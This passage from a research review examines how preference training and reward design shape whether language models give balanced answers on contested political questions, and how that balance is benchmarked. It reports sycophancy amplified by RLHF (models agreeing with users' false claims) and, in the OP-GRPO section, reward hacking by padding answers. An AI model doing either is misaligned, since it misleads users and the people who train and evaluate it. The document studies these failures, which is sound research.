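To test whether the methods could change stances at all, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt clearly disagreed. They had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always rejected.

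These are the results on abortion for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat:

| Method | Chosen answers | Change in support | Change in neutral | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| PPO | Oppose | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DPO | Support | +0.84 | −0.86 | +0.02 |
| DPO | Oppose | −0.05 | −0.85 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.43 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| SimPO | Oppose | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

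DPO almost eliminated neutral answers on abortion, whichever side the data favoured. Across the 11 topics and both versions of the data, it reduced neutrality in 21 of 22 cases. One-sided preference data can therefore undo the neutral stance that a model learns in SFT.

No pair in this dataset was meant to include a balanced answer, so such answers were neither chosen nor rejected. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so it does nothing to keep a third kind of answer likely. If training makes supporting answers much more likely, the added probability must come from other answers, and on abortion at least 86 percent of the probability was on neutral answers before this training. The experiment shows that a model can easily lose balance when the comparisons leave it out, but it doesn't show that raters dislike balanced answers.

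Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies a stance the model already expresses and only partly shifts the model towards a different one. Their immigration results fit this claim: support rose by 0.53 when the data favoured support, and opposition rose by 0.46 when the data favoured opposition. On abortion, however, the shift towards opposition was larger than the shift towards support.

They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for diverging from the reference model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO has the same penalty built into its loss. DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, so each of its updates could change the model much more. PPO also learns from samples produced by the model it is training, and a model that nearly always answers neutrally will rarely produce the one-sided answers that the reward model could favour.

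The DPO loss implies that a smaller β lets a fully trained model move further from its reference model, as it does in the PPO objective. To match a reward difference of 0.45 between two answers, DPO has to change the log of the odds between them by 0.45/β, which is 4.5 at β = 0.1 and 1.5 at β = 0.3. This contradicts Bhatia and colleagues, who write that smaller values keep the model closer to its reference.

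### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters also respond to features other than balance, and these can change whether the midpoint condition holds if they are more common in either balanced or one-sided answers. If raters add a bonus for length and balanced answers are longer, the bonus raises b. If they add a bonus for confident wording and one-sided answers sound more confident, the bonus raises a and c, and therefore their midpoint. In the voting example, a confidence bonus of more than 1 would make the balanced answer lose.

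Raters who prefer longer answers may appear to prefer balanced ones, because presenting two sides usually takes more words than presenting one. Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that raters favour longer answers overall, although they found that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. The effect may be modest. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only slightly longer on average, and length alone predicted raters' choices poorly. Even a small preference for length would favour balanced answers, but a model could gain the same advantage by arguing one side at greater length. Comparing balanced and one-sided answers of equal length would show whether raters prefer balance itself.

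There is less evidence on confident wording. In the study by Stray and colleagues, one participant praised an answer on gun control for stating a view immediately, without sugar-coating. Participants praised balanced answers for clarity and conciseness less often than the models' default answers, and more often criticised balanced answers for treating unequal sides as equal. These comments suggest that some readers find balanced answers less clear, but they don't show how often confident wording would decide which answer readers prefer in a direct comparison.

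Raters from different sources also reward different things. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used an automated method to find the features that mattered in seven preference datasets. Users of LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, while Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, which raters in two other datasets disliked. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from this kind of arena did little to encourage ethical considerations in answers. A developer who trains on arena votes might therefore get fewer refusals on contested questions, but these findings don't show whether balanced or one-sided answers would replace them.

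Agreement is probably the strongest force against balance when the user's own view is apparent. Researchers call a model's tendency to endorse that view sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how training can increase it. For any trait g of an answer, such as agreeing with the user, light training changes its average level by approximately:

change in g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

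Cov(g, r) is the covariance between the trait and the reward among the reference model's answers. The trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to get higher rewards, whether or not raters cared about the trait itself. The same formula applies whether the trait is length or balance.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its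 SFT version did.

These questions had correct answers, so applying the result to contested questions is an extrapolation, but the voting example suggests why the problem could be worse for them. Suppose the raters are the users who wrote the prompts, and one of them asks, "Compulsory voting is an outrage, isn't it?" Among opponents, the balanced answer beats "no" only 27 percent of the time. The prompt now reveals the user's side, which was previously hidden context, so the reward model can learn to favour "no" here and "yes" for a user with the opposite view. The same raters could therefore train a model to give balanced answers to neutral questions but agree with the user when the question is loaded.

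Recruiting equal numbers of raters from both camps wouldn't fix this. Shapira and colleagues point out that the bias is towards whichever stance the prompt expresses, so examples from opposite sides don't cancel out. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do, because people also favour answers that match their own beliefs. They propose reducing the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. Using this correction for contested questions would require a detector that can distinguish a fair summary of a view from a soft endorsement of it, which they acknowledge is difficult.

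### Less variety from one sample to the next

When preference optimisation favours the balanced answer, it also makes the answers more alike. In the voting example with equal camps, the entropy of the stances falls from 1.36 bits in the reference model to 0.53 bits at β = 0.1. With 80 percent supporters it falls further, to 0.12 bits, because nearly every answer is "yes". Low entropy can therefore occur with balanced answers, as Lake and colleagues found in Llama 2's chat version, or with one-sided ones.

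In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found a loss of variety that left answers one-sided. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the probability that each model gave to each option with the public's answers. Their score is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, scaled so that a perfect match scores 1 and the greatest possible mismatch scores 0. If the public split 60 to 40 on a question with two options, a model that split the same way would score 1, and one that gave 99 percent to the more popular option would score 0.61.

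The newer models, trained on human feedback, matched public opinion less well than base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden more than 99 percent approval. Santurkar and colleagues observed that such models tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. But the result can't be attributed to preference optimisation alone, since these models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The multiple-choice format also ruled out a balanced answer, as the political quizzes mentioned earlier did.

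Less variety in a model's answers can be desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but shouldn't assert in half of its answers. Training is meant to concentrate on the correct answer when a question is settled, but when it is contested, the harm from losing variety depends on what the remaining answer contains.

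The penalty in the objective preserves some of the variety in the reference model's answers. In the example with equal camps, "yes" and "no" have equal rewards, so they keep the reference model's ratio of five to four at every value of β, even though the raters are split evenly. A higher β would keep more of both answers, but it wouldn't bring their ratio any closer to the raters' even split.

Some recent methods train directly on pairwise preferences instead of first reducing them to one score per answer. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the mix of answers that does best against its strongest possible rival. Without a penalty, it chooses a mix only when no single answer beats all the others, for example when most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The voting example always has a single winner, so a model trained this way would always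 answer "both" when the camps are equal and "yes" when 80 percent are supporters. This method therefore wouldn't restore the variety either.

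## Training aimed directly at balance

In ordinary preference optimisation, balanced answers become common only if raters prefer them. A developer can instead decide what a good answer to a contested question looks like and reward the model for giving one.

### Written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has trained its Claude models this way since early 2024, in a process it calls character training. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to a set of traits written in the first person. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". On subjects such as abortion and gun control, Claude should discuss different perspectives "without expressing personal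 opinions or taking sides".

In the KL-penalised objective, the reward is now based on how closely an answer fits these traits rather than on raters' preferences, so the relative size of the two camps no longer matters. When 80 percent of the raters in the earlier example supported compulsory voting, their choices favoured "yes", but a reward for not taking sides would still favour "both". The outcome depends on how the traits are worded and how well the training procedure identifies answers that fit them.

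Anthropic gives no comparison between models trained with and without these traits. It also puts similar instructions in Claude's system prompt, the text the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai, and it used that prompt when it tested Claude for political bias. The results therefore can't show how much character training contributed.

A longer document, the constitution, sets out the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data. On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information and, like most professionals who deal with the public, not to offer unrequested opinions. Claude should try to present several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". On settled questions, it should maintain "factual accuracy and comprehensiveness"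 even if the subject is politically sensitive.

The constitution doesn't require balance in every answer. If a user asks for the best case for one viewpoint, Claude should usually provide it, and businesses that build products on Claude can change the defaults within limits. Users rarely ask directly for a verdict. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent. These rules therefore probably affect how Claude explains an issue more than whether it declines to pick a side.

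OpenAI publishes its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025), which consists mainly of direct instructions to the model, with a chain of command for resolving conflicts between them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists two rules that bear on contested questions: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The closest rule it lists for settled questions is "Do not lie".

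The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising the document around five values, which include honesty and transparency, and helping people to make their own choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. Users can still explicitly override many of the rules, including those at the level where the commentary on version 2.0 placed the two rules about viewpoints. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI relies on rules of action where Anthropic emphasises character. Rules are easier to check answers against, but character traits may offer more guidance in unforeseen situations.

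### A reward for covering more views

Neither company's rules specify how much of a debate an answer should include. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) score this and train a model to increase the score. Their method, OP-GRPO, rewards the model for including as many views as possible from a reference list in a single answer, which is a form of Overton pluralism.

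The reference lists came from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with machine-written perspectives that human annotators assessed. More than half of the 31,028 lists contained at least one view that repeated another. Fu and colleagues removed the repeats and discarded lists with fewer than three views left. If a list had three or four views left, a language model wrote more, which people checked and edited. The final dataset has 30,781 situations with at least five distinct views each.

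Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 machine-written examples, which taught the model to list its views and then summarise them for the reader. During reinforcement learning, a program compares every view in the model's list with every reference view, using a similarity model that Fu and colleagues had trained for the purpose. This example has invented scores for an answer about compulsory voting:

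| View in the answer | Reference: voting is a duty | Reference: people may abstain | Reference: turnout helps the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voting is a civic duty" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "Citizens owe their country a vote" | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| "The right to vote includes staying at home" | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Suppose a match requires a score of at least 0.60. OP-GRPO pairs a view with a reference only if each is the other's best match, then removes both and looks for further pairs. It pairs "civic duty" with the first reference and "staying at home" with the second. The remaining view scores only 0.35 against the remaining reference, so it earns nothing. Matching each view to its closest reference would have counted all three, although the first two make the same point.

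The reward has three parts:

coverage = matched reference views / all reference views

uniqueness = distinct views in the answer / all views in the answer

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for correct format

The answer in the table covers two of the three references. It has two distinct views among its three, assuming that the program recognises the first two as near-duplicates. With full marks for format, its reward is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. (The actual method awards the first two parts in steps rather than continuously.)

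The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers receive rewards of 1.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the last two less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from the reference model keep the changes small. Because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt, a prompt with twelve reference views isn't at a disadvantage for being harder to cover. But if all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

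Every reference view has equal weight, so the model gets as much reward for covering a minority's view as for covering the majority's. This removes the advantage that a large group of raters has in ordinary preference data.

Fu and colleagues then measured coverage on new situations from the same dataset. A separate classifier estimated the probability that an answer expressed each reference view, and the table shows the average probability on a scale from 0 to 100. All the models had already gone through alignment training.

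| Model | Ordinary prompt | Explicit request for several views | Ordinary prompt after OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |

Ordinary aligned models evidently leave out many views unless someone asks for them, and these small models left out many even when asked. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 39.2 when asked explicitly.

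The real gap between prompting and training is probably smaller than the gap in these scores, because the trained models had learned the phrasing and level of detail of the reference lists, which the prompted models had never seen. On OP-Bench, a separate test of coverage, Qwen2.5-3B improved only from 0.326 with an explicit request to 0.359 after training, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.441 with a request. The improvement also combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute all of it to the reward.

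Results depended heavily on the details of the reward. On situations with five reference views, Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6 with the full method but only 39.4 without one-to-one matching. Dropping the uniqueness reward barely changed coverage, but answers kept getting longer during training. Fu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward by padding its answers to find more matches rather than by doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage lowered the score to 43.7.

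### A neutral point of view from 300 examples

OP-GRPO needed thousands of reference lists, but Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) used only 300 examples in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*. They adapted their target from Wikipedia's neutral-point-of-view policy, under which an article describes a dispute without taking part in it.

Four writers produced questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States. Each writer researched the topics, and the others criticised the drafts. The writers deliberately made some answers one-sided, because a reward model can also learn from bad examples. Annotators then scored every answer from 0 to 5. An answer complaining that Americans can enlist before they can legally drink scored 0, while a short answer that explained both sides of the drinking-age debate scored 4.

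They started with a model of about 20 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. Their main method updates about 4 million added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They first fine-tuned the model on the 132 best answers. They then trained a reward model on all 300 scores and used it for reinforcement learning, again changing only the added parameters.

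The test used the 89 topics and 30 new ones in ten templates, such as "Tell me more about [topic]" and "Everyone should back up [topic], right?" A larger model judged the answers. When the prompt included an instruction to use a neutral point of view, parameter-efficient fine-tuning alone produced neutral answers 97.06 percent of the time, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 99.08 percent. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60.25 to 85.21 percent, and the share free of oversimplification from 68.74 to 91.43 percent. Fine-tuning alone had already made nearly all the answers neutral, so reinforcement learning mainly made them more informative.

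An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has separate results for training topics and new ones. The figures below are percentages. The prompt included the instruction for every method.

| Method | Neutral, training topics | Neutral, new topics | Supporting details, training topics | Supporting details, new topics |
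|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.56 | 79.67 | 36.85 | 30.67 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | 94.94 | 92.33 | 80.00 | 53.67 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 96.83 | 95.03 | 84.05 | 62.91 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 96.85 | 97.67 | 58.31 | 66.00 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 98.99 | 99.33 | 84.94 | 86.00 |

Models trained by updating all the parameters lost more than 20 percentage points of supporting detail on new topics, but only two or three points of neutrality. They seem to have learned the two-sided format generally, while their ability to supply supporting detail depended more on the topics they had trained on. Models trained with parameter-efficient methods showed no significant loss on new topics. However, the new topics were also American controversies, and the questions used the same ten templates,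 so the test didn't cover new kinds of request.

The order of training also mattered. Without the instruction in the prompt, the original model was neutral about 40 percent of the time. Parameter-efficient reinforcement learning alone raised this only to about 49 percent, but fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised it to about 94 percent. This fits the earlier argument that supervised fine-tuning has to make balanced answers common before a reward can reinforce them. But the rarity of balanced answers can't fully explain the result, because the original model already gave neutral answers fairly often.

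The supporting details may be false. One sample answer from the best model includes the claim that in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled partisan gerrymandering "not unconstitutional". The Court actually ruled that federal courts can't decide such cases. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their models invent things, and training on 300 examples is unlikely to prevent this.

The target can also conflict with what a user wants. In one test prompt, a user who opposes online anonymity asks for arguments against it. The original model gave five, but the fine-tuned model also gave arguments in favour. Hoffmann and colleagues count this as success because they score neutrality regardless of how loaded the question is. Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, Claude should usually make the case the user asked for.

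### Labels for one-sided training data

The methods described so far train on balanced examples or reward balance. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested whether a model can become more even-handed when every training answer is biased. They told the model about the bias, hoping it would associate the slant with a label rather than adopt it as its default.

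They created 3,240 pairs of political prompts and had a Claude model answer each prompt in one of four editorial styles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned an aligned model, Llama 3.1 8B, under three conditions. In the first, every prompt included the correct label for the answer's style. The second was a baseline with no labels. The third was a control with labels in random order, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference.

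Harris and colleagues tested the model on 1,350 new pairs of prompts from Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, which compares the help a model gives with the same kind of request from opposite political sides. The prompts carried the label "UNBIASED", which the model had never seen in training.

| Condition | Even-handedness | Rate of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels in training | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
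| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct labels raised even-handedness by about 15 percentage points over both controls. Since shuffled labels didn't help, the model must have learned what the labels meant. It had seen four points on a political scale and could apply the pattern to a fifth description. The result also fits the mixture of authors described earlier, because a label identifies the kind of author the model is imitating and leaves the other kinds available.

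But the original model did better than all three fine-tuned versions. Biased data lowered even-handedness by about 32 points, and correct labels recovered roughly half of that. The method could therefore help a developer who can't avoid biased data, but the experiment gives no reason to add such data on purpose. Harris and colleagues also caution that the grader was a Claude model closely related to the one that wrote the training answers, so it may have scored familiar writing higher.

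### When the evidence favours one side

The main objection to rewarding balance is that it can mislead readers when the evidence is one-sided. Someone who reads two equally long paragraphs for and against a claim may conclude that experts are evenly divided, even if every sentence in them is true. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, makes the general point that there are many ways to deceive people with true facts alone.

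The OP-GRPO reward could encourage false balance. If a prompt asked whether vaccines cause autism, and one of the five reference views was that they do, covering that view would add a fifth of 1.5, or 0.3, to the reward, as much as the whole uniqueness bonus. Adding that the evidence contradicts that view would not increase the reward. This case is hypothetical, and the real reference lists deal with values, rights and duties, where such errors are less likely.

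Hoffmann and colleagues took a more deliberate risk by departing from Wikipedia's policy and choosing not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. They excluded topics on which there is a scientific consensus, but kept vaccine mandates, alternative medicine and the teaching of creationism in schools. They wanted people to feel represented by the answers, and they cite research suggesting that this makes people less defensive and more willing to listen. People can reasonably disagree about a vaccine mandate, but the evidence on whether the vaccine works may be clear. A model that learns to give equal standing to every argument about the mandate could easily do the same with claims about whether the vaccine works.

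These experiments don't show how often that happens, because none of them tested models on settled questions. The nearest evidence is the survey by Stray, Yang and colleagues, in which some readers complained that balanced answers treated unequal sides as equal. But the survey covered divisive issues, so some of these readers may have thought only that their own side was stronger.

One reply is that balance should apply only to contested questions, as in the constitution's condition that they lack "empirical or moral consensus". Many questions lack only moral consensus. For these, the model has to separate the question of values from the question of evidence, as with compulsory voting and the effect of fines, and it could mistake either for the other.

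Another reply is that fair treatment doesn't have to mean equal treatment. Under Wikipedia's policy, which Hoffmann and colleagues quote, editors should state uncontested facts as facts and avoid "a false impression of parity" between a widely held view and a fringe one. A model trained on this standard could mention that some people believe vaccines cause autism while saying plainly that vaccines don't. It is hard to decide whose support should determine how much weight each view gets, because support among experts and the public can differ greatly, and on a purely moral question it isn't obvious who the experts are.

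Defenders of balance can also argue that a developer who worries a lot about false balance may treat open questions as settled, and a popular model would then give millions of people the same one-sided answer. Which error is worse depends on the question. False balance about a vaccine could harm someone's health, while a one-sided answer about compulsory voting could unfairly influence a political choice. A developer could try to reduce both errors by including settled questions in the training data and rewarding plain answers to them.

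### Who chooses the reasonable views

Each of these methods depends on somebody's judgement about which views to include. In OP-GRPO, language models proposed the views and human annotators assessed them. Fu and colleagues warn that the lists may still favour the values of majority groups. The model being trained earns no reward for covering a view that is missing from the list.

In the neutral-point-of-view dataset, the four writers largely decided what counted as neutral. They differed in religion and came from Brazil, France and the United States, but all were between 20 and 40 years old. They chose topics from existing lists of controversies and dropped any example they still disagreed on after two rounds of revision. Dropping these examples probably made the dataset more consistent, but it may also have removed the disputes in which fairness is hardest to define. Hoffmann and colleagues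 explicitly leave open where the views should come from and how neutrality should be defined.

Company staff write the rules and decide how to apply them in training. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. In the constitution, it admits that its broader ethical aims are "not fully neutral" and says it tries to make value judgements that a wide range of people could accept. For an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Some of their comments led to changes, but the company said the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

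Stray proposes leaving more of the judgement to the people who disagree. Under Stray's definition, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Suppose 80 percent of one side and 60 percent of the other approve of one answer, while 65 percent of each side approve of another. If the sides are the same size, the first answer has higher average approval, at 70 percent, but only the second has equal approval from both sides.

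A developer can't use this test to determine which questions are controversial or who counts as a side. If they applied it to a settled question, a small group of dissenters would have as much influence over the answer as everyone else.

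## How balance in an answer is measured

All the results so far depend on how the answers were scored. Some measures score a single answer by the position it takes or the number of viewpoints it contains. Others compare a model's answers to opposite requests or rely on readers' opinions. An answer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Stance labels

The simplest measure gives each answer one label. Lake and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 sort answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". They told it to use "both" only for answers that provide information from the positive and the negative perspective, but didn't specify how much.

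A token mention of the second side could therefore be enough for GPT-4 to label an answer "both". For example, it might give either "yes" or "both" to the invented answer "Compulsory voting makes parties listen to everyone and costs little, although some people dislike being told what to do." If the label were "both", the answer would count the same as a full account of the debate.

The labels also work only for questions with exactly two sides. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, criticise such questions as unrealistic and unsuitable for a benchmark. Labels from different studies can be hard to compare. For example, Bhatia and colleagues include refusals under "neutral", whereas Lake and colleagues would count them as "other".

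These weaknesses matter more when we compare two aligned models that both usually mention two sides than when the difference between models is large, as it was between the base and chat versions of Llama 2.

### Coverage and validity

Counting viewpoints gives more detail. It requires a reference set of views that people hold or consider defensible. Coverage is the share of these views that appear in the answer, as in the OP-GRPO reward. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with a second fraction:

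validity = views in the answer that match a reference view / all views in the answer

Suppose the reference set for compulsory voting has five views, and an answer gives four views, three of which match views in the set. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75.

Coverage alone is easy to inflate. If the model adds six more views and only one of them matches the reference set, coverage rises to 0.8, but validity falls to 0.4 because six of the ten views in the answer now have no match. Paraphrases can also inflate the count, which is why OP-GRPO matched views one to one.

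Both fractions depend on who supplied the reference views. If the list omits a reasonable view, an answer that includes it scores lower on validity. Collecting views from the public can reduce this risk. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes splitting people's free-form responses into separate claims and checking how many of those claims a model's answer covers.

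Neither fraction measures how well an answer presents each view. An answer with three paragraphs for one side and six words for the other can score 1.0 on both.

### DebateQA

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of coverage. Its 2,941 questions come from the web and from earlier datasets, including ConflictingQA. For each question, the researchers retrieved three to five documents from trusted kinds of website. GPT-4 extracted the distinct viewpoints from these documents and wrote an explanation of each. Three annotators checked the results, and the researchers removed 767 viewpoints that at least two annotators rejected.

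The main score, perspective diversity, uses a small language model as the evaluator. The evaluator receives the tested model's answer, followed by the request "Please restate." The score measures how well the evaluator then predicts each reference viewpoint:

perspective diversity = average perplexity of the reference viewpoints, given the answer

A viewpoint is easier for the evaluator to predict if the answer already contains it, so lower scores are better. (Xu and colleagues write the formula as a sum, but the scores they report are too low to be sums.) With GPT-2 as the evaluator, the rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with people's rankings. Asking GPT-4o to count the perspectives in each answer gave a correlation of only 0.40.

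The other score, dispute awareness, is the share of answers that acknowledge that the question is debatable. These are the results for six of the 12 models tested:

| Model | Average length in tokens | Perspective diversity (lower is better) | Dispute awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 86% |
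| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 141 | 5.28 | 90% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 79% |

Ranking the 12 models by answer length gives almost the same order as ranking them by perspective diversity, with a correlation of 0.97. Longer answers have room for more views, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But when Xu and colleagues asked for answers of equal length, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank. Much of that lead seems to reflect default answer length. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. GPT-4o mini improved from 3.91 to 2.13 when the prompt asked for a comprehensive answer.

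Dispute awareness is easier to satisfy because a hedged answer such as "People disagree about this" passes without giving any arguments. One of the two evaluators for this score could barely distinguish answers that acknowledged the dispute from answers that didn't. It agreed with human labels on 74 percent of answers, but most answers did acknowledge the dispute, so an evaluator that gave nearly every answer that label would usually be right.

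The reference viewpoints also have problems. On whether birth order influences personality, one viewpoint is that it has no meaningful effect on the five broad personality traits, and another is that it has no effect on four of them. An answer that makes this one point gets credit twice. On how crop circles form, the researchers' diagram of their method includes the view that extraterrestrials made them. Rewarding an answer for covering that view encourages false balance. The annotators checked whether each viewpoint came from the documents and addressed the question, but not whether it was defensible.

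### OvertonBench

For their benchmark, OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans whether an answer represented them. The participants were chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about politics and 45 were about wider values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

Each participant answered three questions in their own words. They then read eight models' answers to each question and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants, marking whether they agreed with each one. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the answer was at least 4.

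A weighted version of the score counts each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61 and 5 percent of participants, so its coverage was 0.33 and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

Average coverage, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The score was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The ranking depended heavily on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini did best and DeepSeek V3 worst, but on the other questions DeepSeek V3 did best and o4-mini was significantly below average.

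An answer with a coverage of 0.4 may include more than 40 percent of the views, because people who find their view in the answer may still give a rating of 3, below the threshold of 4, when other views surround it. Some groups were also small. About 60 people answered each question, and on a question about firing government workers, the algorithm found 19 viewpoints, or about three people per group. One person's rating could therefore decide whether the answer covered a viewpoint. Lowering the threshold to as little as 3.6 kept the same three models at the top of the ranking but changed the order of the others.

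Because repeating the survey for every new model is expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the participants. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and ratings of other answers, and had it predict how the participant would rate a new one. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 they got by using the average of the participant's other ratings as the prediction.

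Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated rankings. They got this figure by replacing the human ratings with automated ones for one model at a time, while keeping the human ratings for the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their automated scores on the political questions, the correlation with the human ranking is 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the automated judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

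Fu and colleagues also argue that this judge often favours answers that take one stance, because it has to decide whether a single user would feel that the whole answer represents their view. When they used the benchmark to test OP-GRPO, they changed the prompt so that the judge decides whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. They acknowledge that this measures inclusion rather than whether people feel represented. Their scores therefore aren't comparable with those from the human survey.

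The objection is partly right. Satisfying just one group per question would score only 0.17, so the benchmark does penalise narrow answers. But a one-sided answer may satisfy several groups on the side it favours, while a balanced answer that everybody rates at 3 scores zero.

### The same request from opposite sides

Many political requests don't call for a balanced answer. A user who asks for an essay in favour of compulsory voting wants a one-sided essay. A fairer test is whether a user who asks for an essay against it gets equally good help. This is called even-handedness, and judging it requires comparing the two answers.

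Anthropic measures it with the Paired Prompts test, whose 1,350 pairs of requests cover 150 topics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A grader model then gives three scores:

- *Even-handedness* is the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- *Opposing perspectives* is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument.
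- *Refusals* is the share of requests that the model declines.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results for six models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader:

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

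The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Claude and GPT-5 weren't tested under quite the same conditions, because Claude was asked in its system prompt to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic notes that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

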